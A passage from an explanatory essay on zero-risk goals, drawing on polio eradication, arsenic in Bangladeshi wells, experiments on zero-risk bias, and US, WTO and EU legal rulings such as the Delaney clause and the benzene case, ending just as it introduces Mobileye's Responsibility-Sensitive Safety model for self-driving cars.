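| Vaccine-derived type 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Vaccine-derived type 2 | 228 | 80 |
| Vaccine-derived type 3 | 15 | 9 |

The count of wild polio cases has risen since August. Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and Pakistan had 12 by 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). That makes at least 54, more than in all of 2025. The world had six cases in 2021, so the count has been much closer to zero than this and then risen again.

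If wild poliovirus type 1 had disappeared on the first day of 2025, the world would have reached zero wild polio. But vaccine-derived viruses cause the same disease, and they would still have led to 246 cases of paralysis that year, about five times as many as the wild virus actually caused.

Africa is already in this position. The continent's WHO region received its certificate for wild polio in 2020. (Malawi and Mozambique had nine wild cases between them in 2021 and 2022, from a virus that had arrived from Pakistan.) Yet the region recorded 183 detections of poliovirus between January and July 2026, of which 133 were vaccine-derived type 2, as Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026) reports. The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication is blunt about it: "In effect, WPVs have been replaced with VDPVs". (The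 abbreviations stand for wild and vaccine-derived polioviruses.)

Eradicating wild type 2 contributed to the outbreaks. Once that virus was gone, the only type 2 still circulating came from the vaccine, so in April 2016 countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine. The reasoning resembles Kletz's, since a vaccine virus that nobody swallows cannot mutate. But vaccine-derived type 2 was still circulating in places, and children born after the change had little immunity to it. In Kletz's terms, the countries had removed a barrier before they had removed the whole source. Health workers fought the outbreaks with more type 2 oral vaccine, which started some new ones. They now mostly use a version that is less likely to mutate back into a harmful form.

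Wealthier countries mostly use an injected vaccine made of killed virus, which cannot cause polio. It protects the child from paralysis but is worse than oral vaccine at stopping infection in the gut, so the campaign still relies on oral vaccine where the virus is spreading. Its planners assume that countries will stop using oral vaccine in 2031 if they first meet a series of conditions. One condition is certification that wild type 1 is gone, which the commission does not expect before 2029. Even after that, some people with weak immune systems may carry vaccine virus for years. In 2025 Algeria had the first documented outbreak strain traced to such a patient.

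The campaign has therefore widened its aim. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022) describes the goal as a world free of all polioviruses, wild or not.

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch from drinking water. A campaign of water filters and health education cut human cases from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. But the worm turned out to infect dogs too, and an infected dog that wades into a pond can contaminate it for a whole village. Even after a year with no human cases, infected dogs could still spread the worm to people.

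### How broadly to describe a cause

When the swimming pool switches to bleach, its risk from leaking chlorine cylinders drops to zero. But pools also use acid to adjust their water, and delivery drivers sometimes pump it into the bleach tank by mistake, where the two react and give off chlorine gas. Parents care whether their children breathe chlorine, whatever container it came from, so "poisoning by chlorine gas" is a better description of the cause than "a leak from a cylinder".

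The manager could go further and promise no harm from "chemicals", which would cover cleaning fluid, sun cream allergies and arguably the water itself. A promise of no harm from "anything dangerous at the pool" would be as open-ended as a promise of safety from every hazard, and no inspector could finish checking it. Terms such as "human error" and "preventable deaths" can have the same effect less obviously, because after almost any death someone can find something that a person could have done differently.

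A narrow description causes the opposite problem. The manager could promise that nobody will die from a cylinder that leaks during a thunderstorm, and she would almost certainly be right, even if she did nothing about the cylinders. In general, if every cause on list *C*₁ is also on list *C*₂, then

P(harm from *C*₁) ≤ P(harm from *C*₂).

Zero risk from a list of causes guarantees zero risk from any shorter list drawn from it, but not the other way round. Anyone who wants to reach zero more easily therefore has a reason to shorten the list or describe the causes more narrowly.

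A useful description usually identifies a mechanism that people can remove or block, and covers all the ways it does the harm. For polio, "wild poliovirus" leaves out most current cases. "Any poliovirus" covers all paralysis from polio, and people could in principle eliminate all of it. "Anything that suddenly paralyses a child" would add tens of thousands of cases a year from other infections, nerve disorders and injuries, and no single campaign could deal with them all.

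A narrow claim can still be honest if it is a step towards a broader one. Certifying wild type 2 on its own was reasonable, because it let the campaign turn its attention to the other types. Problems begin when people treat the narrow claim as if it were the broader one.

These questions help to tell an honest list from one that someone drew up because it was easy to meet:

- How much of the past harm would the list have covered? If the pool had 12 serious accidents in ten years and chlorine caused one of them, a promise about chlorine leaves out 11 twelfths of the problem.
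- Could the claim plausibly have turned out false? A promise of zero shark attacks at the pool costs nothing.
- Is there a reason for each exclusion, other than that the excluded harm is hard to prevent?
- Does harm from similar causes that are not on the list rise as the listed harm falls?
- Does whoever classifies the harm gain from a low count?
- Would someone who heard only the short version of the claim be surprised by what it leaves out?

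The goal of zero wild polio does well on most of these. When the campaign began in 1988, wild virus caused nearly all polio, and scientists did not recognise that vaccine-derived virus could cause outbreaks until 2000, when one occurred on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. So nobody left vaccine-derived virus out to make the goal easier. WHO also publishes both counts in the same document, so readers can compare them. But wild virus caused only 52 of the 298 cases in 2025, or 17%, so the goal no longer covers most polio cases.

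The goal does worst on the last question. Certificates specify wild poliovirus, but people easily shorten this to "polio-free". Vaccine-derived viruses caused 74 cases of paralysis in Nigeria in 2025. A parent there who had heard that Africa was polio-free could reasonably have thought that a child no longer needed the vaccine.

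## When removing one risk entirely leaves more risk overall

A promise of zero risk from one cause can be true and still be the wrong thing to aim for, if the same money would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Suppose a sailor on a fishing boat has a 2% chance of dying over the next ten years because the boat capsizes, and a 0.1% chance of dying because its gas cooker explodes. If the two dangers are independent, the sailor's total risk is one minus the product of the chances of escaping each:

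1 − (0.98 × 0.999) ≈ 2.1%.

With more causes, the product simply gets longer: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ).

The owner can afford either an electric cooker, which makes a gas explosion impossible, or extra ballast, which halves the risk of capsizing. The cooker leaves a total risk of 2.0%. The ballast eliminates neither danger but leaves a total risk of 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.1%. A cheap measure that cut the risk of capsizing by a twentieth would reduce the total risk about as much as the cooker.

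The result hardly depends on whether the two kinds of accident are independent. If rough seas cause both, the total risk before any improvement could be as low as 2.0%, but it can't exceed 2.1%, and the ballast is still far better.

The cooker leaves more risk than the ballast would have, but neither measure makes the boat more dangerous than it was. Removing a risk raises the total only if doing so introduces or increases another risk.

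### Saved from one cause, killed by another

Counting the deaths from a single cause can exaggerate how many its removal would prevent. For example, in a group of 1,000 elderly people, a disease might kill 10% over ten years if nothing else did, and other causes might kill 30% if the disease did not. If the risks are independent, 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37% of the group die, or 370 people. If both risks are also steady over the decade, about 84 of the 370 die of the disease. Removing the disease would prevent only 70 deaths in that decade, because other causes would then kill 300 people.

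A perfect cure would reduce the deaths to 300. It would prevent 70 deaths rather than 84, because 14 of the people it saved would die of something else within the ten years. Statisticians call this the problem of competing causes, or competing risks. If the people who catch the disease are frailer than the rest, the cure would prevent even fewer deaths.

Over a lifetime the cure prevents no deaths, but it may give people many more years, so years of life are often a better measure than deaths. Because causes of death compete, the cure also distorts the statistics for the others. In this example, deaths from other causes rise from 286 to 300 even though none of those causes has become more dangerous.

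### Wells in Bangladesh

Substitution exposes people to a hazard they would otherwise have avoided. When a river town shut off its water supply, for example, the fire hydrants ran dry.

Many people in rural Bangladesh used to drink from ponds and rivers, which spread diarrhoeal disease. From the 1970s, the government and UNICEF promoted tube wells, which draw underground water containing far fewer germs. Standard water tests then did not include arsenic, which occurs naturally in the sediment there and can cause cancer after years of drinking. Officials confirmed the contamination in 1993. In 2000, Smith, Lingas and Rahman estimated in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* that 35 to 77 million people were at risk.

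A national campaign then tested the wells and urged families to stop drinking from contaminated ones. In 2011 the economists Field, Glennerster and Hussam compared households within the same villages, where arsenic levels vary a lot over short distances. Before people knew about the arsenic, child mortality was similar whether or not a household's land was contaminated. After 2000 it was 27% higher for households on contaminated land. The economists think these families had gone back to ponds or distant wells, and that their children were swallowing more germs.

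The wells were meant to protect people from germs, but they exposed them to arsenic. Leaving the wells to avoid arsenic then exposed some of their children to germs again. Neither change was necessarily a mistake, since the wells probably prevented many infections and leaving them will prevent cancers that would have appeared decades later. But judging either measure requires counting the hazard it added as well as the one it was meant to remove.

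### Two landfills

People often prefer to eliminate one risk even when another option would reduce total risk by more. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. For a frequently cited demonstration, *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (1993), Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther mailed a questionnaire to about 2,360 American judges, legislators, economists, environmentalists, experts on waste policy, and heads of oil and chemical companies. Only 433 replied, with return rates from 9% for legislators to 45% for judges, so the sample does not represent those groups.

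One question described two cities whose landfills contaminated the groundwater. The landfill in the larger city, with two million people, would cause eight cancers a year, and the one in the smaller city, with one million, would cause four. Respondents ranked three plans:

| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cancers prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
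| Clean the smaller city's site completely | 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's site | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

Complete cleaning prevents the fewest cancers, but 42% of the people who saw this version did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. The other respondents saw a version in which complete cleaning also reduced the larger city's cancers to six, so all three plans prevented six. Of these respondents, 18% ranked complete cleaning first.

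These figures are weaker evidence of a bias than they seem. If people had ranked the plans at random, two thirds would not have put complete cleaning last, and a third would have put it first. Most respondents got the arithmetic right, and when the plans were equally good, complete cleaning was not especially popular. The 42% also includes anyone who put another plan last for a different reason, such as thinking it unfair to do so little for the smaller city. The 11% who thought the worst plan was the best are clearer evidence of a bias. Economists and waste experts showed the bias least. Baron and colleagues warn that a mailed questionnaire can't establish why people answered as they did.

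Another of their questions described buried waste that was "completely harmless to people". Even so, 17% of respondents said that the company responsible should clean it up regardless of the cost. (Some may have been thinking of animals.)

### The price of the last five injuries

Stronger evidence comes from *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987). The researchers interviewed about 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person examined a bottle of insecticide or toilet cleaner with a professionally printed label. The interviewer said that the product caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and harm from inhaling it, and that each kind occurred 15 times per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers then said how much more they would pay for safer versions.

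Economic theory predicts that each further reduction should be worth slightly less than the one before, partly because people have less money left after paying for the earlier ones. The average answers imply these prices per bottle for successive cuts in both kinds of injury:

| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
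|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

The middle step fits the theory but the last one does not. Parents of young children said they would pay over ten times as much to remove the last five insecticide injuries as to remove the five before them. In each group, between 59% and 75% of people valued the last step more than the middle one, so the averages do not just reflect a few unusual respondents. Nobody had to pay, so the dollar amounts are less reliable than the pattern.

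When the interviewers asked the same shoppers about one extra injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, 62% to 77% said they would not buy the product at any discount. These people might well reject a new formula that removed 15 injuries and added one.

### Certainty and half an insurance policy

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, had already found a similar pattern in choices about money. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of people chose the certain sum. They then divided both probabilities by four, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the option with the larger prize. Under the standard theory of rational choice, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change anyone's preference. Kahneman and Tversky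 called the extra appeal of a sure thing the certainty effect.

The effect still appears in recent work. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (2023), 409 participants rated the less likely prize about a third of a standard deviation lower when the alternative was certain.

Kahneman and Tversky also asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they had trouble deciding whether insurance against fire or theft was worth its price. The insurer then offers a policy at half the premium. If the damage happens on an odd day of the month, the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers the loss. If it happens on an even day, the insurer refunds the payment and covers nothing. Standard theory implies that a risk-averse person who finds full insurance only just worth buying should prefer this policy, but 80% of the students turned it down.

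*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) found that people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay. That is over $200 on a $1,000 premium, whereas expected utility theory, under plausible assumptions, implies a discount close to $10.

Kahneman and Tversky explain such choices by supposing that people overweight small probabilities but give zero no weight. In an invented example, if a 2% risk feels like 6% and a 1% risk feels like 4%, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% removes two percentage points of felt risk, while cutting it from 1% to zero removes four.

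### Zero by description

The same protection can be more appealing when it is described as eliminating a risk. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) point out that a policy covering fire but not flood gives full protection against fire, but only reduces the overall chance of losing one's property. They also describe an experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein with an imaginary vaccine that reduces the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as always working against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working half the time. Both strains caused identical symptoms, so the chance of falling ill was the same under either description.

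The first description is a named-cause zero, and it makes the vaccine more appealing but no better. Silverstein (2019) studied such descriptions in three more experiments with a total of 947 people. In one comparison, they influenced people who were good with numbers as much as those who were not.

How people choose between risk reductions also depends on what they compare the results with. Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, offered people a choice between a large reduction in one risk and smaller, equal reductions in two. Both options had the same overall effect. When the descriptions compared each result with the present situation, people preferred to reduce both risks equally, unless one of them could be reduced to zero. More people saw that the options were equally good when the descriptions compared each result with an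 ideal of no risk.

But the bias varies with the task. *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias* (2017) compared questionnaires with behavioural tasks in four studies. Participants chose zero risk more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones, and a person who chose it in one task was not especially likely to choose it in another. They seemed to find zero risk more suitable for lottery urns than for patients, where fairness also influenced their choices. This makes it doubtful that people have a general preference for zero risk.

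### Is the preference a mistake?

People who pay extra for zero risk may have noticed a benefit that the experimenter did not count. The landfill question gave the number of cancers and said that funds were limited, but not what would happen to the sites after cleaning. If a completely clean site needs no more monitoring, the savings might prevent another cancer elsewhere, so that complete cleaning would do as well as the other plans.

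Respondents might also have feared that partly cleaned sites would get worse again. Suppose the partly cleaned sites return to their original state after five years, while the clean site stays clean. Over 20 years, cleaning both sites partly prevents 6 × 5 = 30 cancers, while cleaning the smaller city's site completely prevents (5 × 5) + (4 × 15) = 85. This kind of reasoning justified pursuing smallpox to the last case. It also fits Ritov and colleagues' finding that people value eliminating a risk less if its source remains.

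Complete removal can also make compliance easier to check. An inspector can see at a glance that a boat has no gas cooker, but may need an hour to confirm that a cooker is safe. There can be financial benefits too. The EPA (2017), the American environmental regulator, reports that homes near the worst waste sites lost more than $10,000 in value, and presumes that complete cleaning would restore it. Exaggerated fear may account for part of that loss, but a family that has to sell still loses the money.

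The landfill study ruled out none of these reasons. The money gambles ruled out most of them, because after a single draw there is nothing left to monitor, inspect or keep from growing back. Relief from worry is also an unlikely explanation for the vaccine result, since a vaccinated person has the same 10% chance of the same illness under both descriptions. A person might hope for a second vaccine against the other strain, but the question did not promise one. At least part of the preference for zero therefore seems to be a mistake.

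Viscusi and colleagues tested the role of worry more directly. If shoppers were paying for peace of mind, they should have paid a bonus for removing both kinds of injury, because removing only one would still leave them worried about the other. But the price for removing both never differed significantly from the sum of the prices for removing each alone. The researchers concluded that worry and the effort of thinking about risk were not the main causes, and that overestimating small probabilities was a more likely cause. A shopper who hears "5 in 10,000" but imagines 20 in 10,000 will think that removing the remaining risk prevents 20 injuries instead of 5.

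This test does not fully rule out worry as an explanation. Parents would have paid $1.11 more to remove both insecticide injuries together than to remove them separately, but with only 113 parents, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from over $3 more to over $1 less. A parent may also worry about each injury separately, and stop worrying about poisoning once that danger is gone. Ritov and colleagues also found that people were even keener to reduce one risk to zero when another would reach zero too, which is what we would expect if they wanted peace of mind.

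Relief from worry is a benefit if it lasts. Kahneman and Tversky accept that people can reasonably count regret and satisfaction as results of a choice, but note that these feelings may change on reflection. Someone who feels safe because a vaccine always works against one strain may feel less safe after remembering the other strain. Kahneman and Tversky recommend describing a choice in several ways before making it. For the boat's owner, that means comparing "no more gas explosions" with "a total risk of 2.0% instead of 2.1%", then asking whether easier inspections and calmer sailors are worth giving up the ballast.

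## Laws that demand zero risk

American officials must ban a food additive once they find that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and however useful the additive. They may not weigh the cancer risk against other risks, as the owner of a fishing boat can weigh the risk of a gas explosion against the risk of capsizing.

James Delaney, a New York congressman, proposed this rule, which is known as the Delaney clause. Congress put it into a law on food additives in 1958 and another on colour additives in 1960, and a later version covers animal drugs. Other dangers fall under a looser test. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), an article in the magazine Regulation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which has never meant zero risk. A dye that damages the liver in large doses can therefore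 be legal in small ones, while a dye that causes cancer is illegal at any dose.

The clause demands zero risk of cancer from named causes, which are the additives that officials have found to produce it. It does not cover carcinogens (cancer-causing substances) that occur naturally in food.

Delaney acted partly because the FDA had allowed traces of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He wanted the door to such substances "slammed shut and locked". Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended the rule in 1960. He argued that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer, but nobody could say how much of it was safe to eat. He said he would ask Congress to change the law if scientists learned how to determine a safe amount.

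### Two dyes and a peanut

In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA approved both and claimed the authority to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million.

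Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the agency. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the risks were trivial. The judges compared them with the risk from eating one peanut every 250 days. Peanuts may legally contain a little aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and eating them at that rate would give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer. The red dye carried a ninth of that risk.

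The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Under the clause, if an additive causes cancer, officials must not approve it. The passage next to it requires officials to weigh several factors for other dangers, so Congress knew how to give them discretion and had chosen not to. A House committee had also heard and rejected a proposal much like the FDA's, and some members of Congress had said that people could do without a few shades of lipstick.

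The judges saw that the rule could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million could switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way and has a risk of 1 in 10 million. As far as the judges could determine, nobody had pointed this out to Congress. They suggested that the FDA ask Congress for help.

A risk that is trivial for each person can still cause some cases of cancer across a whole country. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used Red No. 19 at the panel's worst-case risk, about 27 would have developed cancer from it during their lives. For Orange No. 17, the chance of even one case would have been about 1 in 80. The FDA's cut-off of one in a million would have allowed up to 240 cases for each dye.

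### Raw tomatoes and tomato paste

The next case concerned pesticides, whose limits the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets. The EPA could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and its residues were legal in processed food if their concentration did not exceed the raw-crop limit. Above that limit, they counted as additives and the Delaney clause applied. If the limit for tomatoes was 5 parts per million, tomato juice with 5 parts per million was legal, but tomato paste with 6 was not.

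In 1988 the EPA listed four pesticides as carcinogens but continued to permit them in foods such as raisins, tomato products and peppermint oil, because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, overruled the agency in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The EPA had cited a National Academy of Sciences report suggesting that the zero-risk rule might bar some pesticides while permitting others with a higher risk of cancer. The court answered that only Congress could change the rule.

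The Supreme Court let the decision stand. At least 32 pesticides were then at risk of a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, and William Reilly, who had headed the EPA, had warned that farmers might replace them with more harmful ones. Fresh food could also be affected because, as the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted, the EPA's policy was to withdraw a pesticide from a raw crop if it could not approve the residues in food made from that crop.

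Cross (1997) explains in *The Consequences of Consensus* that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. Residues in raw and processed foods now have to meet a single standard, a reasonable certainty that they will do no harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out that the clause still applies to other food additives, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it. The EPA had generally treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less as negligible, so pesticides ended up with roughly the standard that the FDA had wanted for dyes.

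Animal drugs have their own exception, which lets farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test finds no residue in the meat. Whether the meat passes therefore depends on how sensitive the test is, since a test that detects one part per billion will find residues that a test for one part per million misses. The FDA eventually tied "no residue" to a one-in-a-million risk as well.

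### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye for sweets, cakes and some medicines. Male rats that ate large amounts of it developed thyroid tumours. In 1987 the FDA was still considering whether the dye caused the tumours directly or by upsetting the rats' hormones, and the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether the clause covered an indirect effect. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye in cosmetics but still allowed it in food.

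After a petition in 2022, the agency finally banned the dye in food and in medicines that people swallow. FDA (2025) describes the decision as "a matter of law". It explains that the hormonal mechanism in male rats does not occur in humans, and that the available science does not support claims that the dye in food puts people at risk. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes, and drug manufacturers have until 18 January 2028. In April 2025 the agency asked food companies to move faster.

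If the FDA is right about the mechanism, the ban will not prevent a single cancer. The clause aims to protect people, but it covers anything that causes cancer in any animal, so it can forbid an additive whose cancer risk to people is already zero. The cost is probably small in this case, because manufacturers can use other colours. (One of them, carmine, which comes from insects, causes severe allergic reactions in a few people.)

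### The case for a bright line

Defenders of the clause can reply that the FDA may be wrong about the rats and that a rule without exceptions protects the public from mistaken or biased estimates.

Laboratories test additives on small numbers of animals. If a dose gives tumours to 1% of animals, a test on 50 of them has about a 60% chance of finding none, so researchers use much higher doses. Somebody then has to estimate what a low dose does to people. Suppose that 20% of the rats in a test develop tumours, and that people receive a dose 10,000 times smaller. Assume for simplicity that rats and people are equally sensitive:

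| Assumption | Estimated risk to a person |
|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to the dose | 1 in 50,000 |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 500 million |
| Doses this low are harmless | 0 |

The experiment cannot show which assumption is correct. The first estimate fails a one-in-a-million test and the other two pass, so a company that wants approval has a reason to argue for one of those two. A low estimate would not help the company under the Delaney clause. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that choosing between assumptions is partly a matter of policy. An industry association had carried out one of the two risk assessments of the cosmetic dyes.

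Discretion can also lead to delay. In 1960 Congress let companies keep selling existing dyes for two and a half years while testing them, and allowed officials to extend the period. Three dyes, including Red No. 3 for some uses, were still on this provisional list in 1987. Advances in testing explain some of the delay, but a fixed deadline would have ended it.

Critics find it absurd to ban a trace of one carcinogen when people eat so many others. The National Academies' *Commentary on Representative Safety Goals and Approaches* notes that nearly every class of natural food contains substances that cause cancer in animals. Flemming argued in 1960 that because people cannot avoid some carcinogens, it was all the more important not to add others deliberately. His argument is a good reason to reject a useless additive, but a weak one when the additive replaces something worse.

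People can still dispute which side of the bright line a substance falls on. After Public Citizen sued, the FDA argued that a dye could cause cancer in animals without "inducing" it in the legal sense. An appeals court rejected this argument, but another upheld the FDA's approval of Green No. 5. That dye contained a carcinogenic impurity, but the FDA had approved it because tests of the whole dye had not shown that it caused cancer.

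Public pressure can defeat the rule. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and Congress blocked the ban. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a mechanism that does not apply to people. The defenders are right that a strict rule makes it harder for a company to persuade a regulator to make an exception, but legislators can still change the law when enough voters want the product.

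### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many industrial solvents, and high exposure to it causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, lowered the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet.

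The law told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee would suffer "material impairment of health". The government took this to mean that workplaces should carry no risk of serious harm, or as little as possible without ruining whole industries. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He concluded that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers with a significant risk. Only four justices supported that reasoning (the fifth vote against OSHA rested on other grounds), but OSHA and later courts have followed it.

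Stevens pointed out that an early draft of the law would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Congress changed "any" to "material" after Senator Peter Dominick asked what employers in Florida were supposed to do about mosquitoes. OSHA had not aimed for zero benzene either. Outdoor air already contained up to 0.5 parts per million, and the agency did not require medical checks for workers exposed to less than that.

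Stevens gave two examples to show how large a significant risk is. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

OSHA might have met this test if it had used a numerical estimate of the risk. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is far closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. OSHA had refused to rely on the estimate, partly because it thought nobody could calculate the benefits precisely. In 1987 it adopted the limit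 of 1 part per million again, this time with calculations of the risk. Because it had relied on a general no-risk policy the first time, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene for another nine years.

### Beef and salmon

World trade law separates the level of safety a country wants from the evidence it needs to restrict imports. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow a treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. The treaty lets them restrict imports to protect health, but only if they base the restrictions on a risk assessment.

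The European Communities, the forerunner of today's European Union, banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the WTO. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that a country may choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. But paragraph 186 excludes from the risk assessment the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will never do harm. The risk must be ascertainable, meaning that a country can find evidence of it.

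The same paragraph sets no minimum size for the risk, so even a tiny one may be enough. According to paragraph 187, countries may also consider dangers outside the laboratory, "where people live and work and die". For instance, they may consider the risk that farmers will give cattle too much of a hormone.

The Europeans lost because their studies showed only that the hormones could cause cancer in general, and none examined the residues in meat from treated cattle. Studies of those residues found five of the six hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The judges had no assessment of the sixth, because the United States and Canada kept their material on it confidential. One scientist at the hearings thought there might be some risk, which the lower panel described as between zero and one in a million. The appeal judges gave his opinion little weight because it did not come from research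 on meat from treated cattle.

Later that year they ruled on Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. Paragraph 125 of the WTO's *Australia* (1998) confirms that a country may choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. To support an import ban, though, its assessment must do the following:

1. Identify the diseases that the country wants to keep out, and the damage they could do.
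2. Evaluate how likely they are to enter and spread, and how likely the damage is.
3. Evaluate how likely they are to enter and spread under each of the measures the country might take.

An assessment can state the likelihood in words rather than numbers, but it isn't enough to say that a disease might arrive. If an assessment found that imports would bring in a certain disease about once in 10,000 years, a country with a goal of zero risk could use that finding to defend a ban.

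Australia's report passed the first step because it covered 24 diseases. It failed the second because it often gave only vague statements that harm was possible, and the third because it did not properly compare other measures, such as heat treatment or testing. The lower panel had also found Australia inconsistent because it admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish. A government that chooses zero risk for salmon has to explain why it accepts more risk from ornamental fish.

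Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and replaced it with import rules. Canada challenged those too, but Taylor reports that a WTO panel upheld nearly all of them because Australia had now based them on proper risk assessments.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

European Union law seems at first to contradict the salmon ruling. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to overturn the ban.

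The court upheld the ban in 2002 but held that the authorities may not set the acceptable level of risk at zero, according to its press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Nobody can prove that a feed additive carries no risk now or in future, so a standard of zero would let officials ban any additive they liked. The court said officials do not need conclusive evidence that a danger is real but may not act on "mere conjecture", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on its decisions.

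The two courts disagree less than they appear to. The WTO judges let a country aim for zero harm from a danger it has evidence of, and the EU court rejected a demand for proof that no danger exists. Australia lost its ban because its evidence was poor, even though it could legally aim for zero. The EU was not allowed to aim for zero but kept its ban because it had good enough evidence. A ban can also eliminate a source of risk where the law does not accept zero risk as the reason for it, because once farmers stop using virginiamycin in feed, that use no longer creates resistant bacteria.

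### Which zeros the law could apply

| Rule | What had to be zero | What happened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney clause for dyes | carcinogens that manufacturers add | courts enforced it | a worse dye may replace a better one |
| Delaney clause for pesticides | carcinogenic residues above the raw-crop limit | courts enforced it until Congress changed the law | farmers might lose low-risk pesticides |
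| OSHA's policy on benzene | any risk of leukaemia, as far as feasible | the Supreme Court rejected it | nine more years at the old limit |
| WTO rules | harm from dangers the country identifies | allowed as a goal, with evidence | detailed studies before a ban |
| EU rules on feed additives | any risk, including hypothetical ones | the court rejected it | some delay while officials gather evidence |

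Courts enforced zero-risk laws when the laws named something that officials could identify and manufacturers could leave out. For example, an inspector can check whether a lipstick contains Orange No. 17. Naming benzene was not enough for courts to require zero risk, because no employer can remove it from the outdoor air, and the government's reading of the law would have applied equally to thousands of other substances.

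Enforceable zero-risk rules lasted or failed largely because of what people had to give up. Congress has kept the Delaney clause for dyes, which most people can do without. But it blocked the ban on saccharin within months, and it exempted pesticide residues four years after the court ruled that the EPA had to apply the clause as written.

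## Driving without causing a crash

Carmakers cannot control other drivers, so they cannot guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore looked for a narrower guarantee that they could prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

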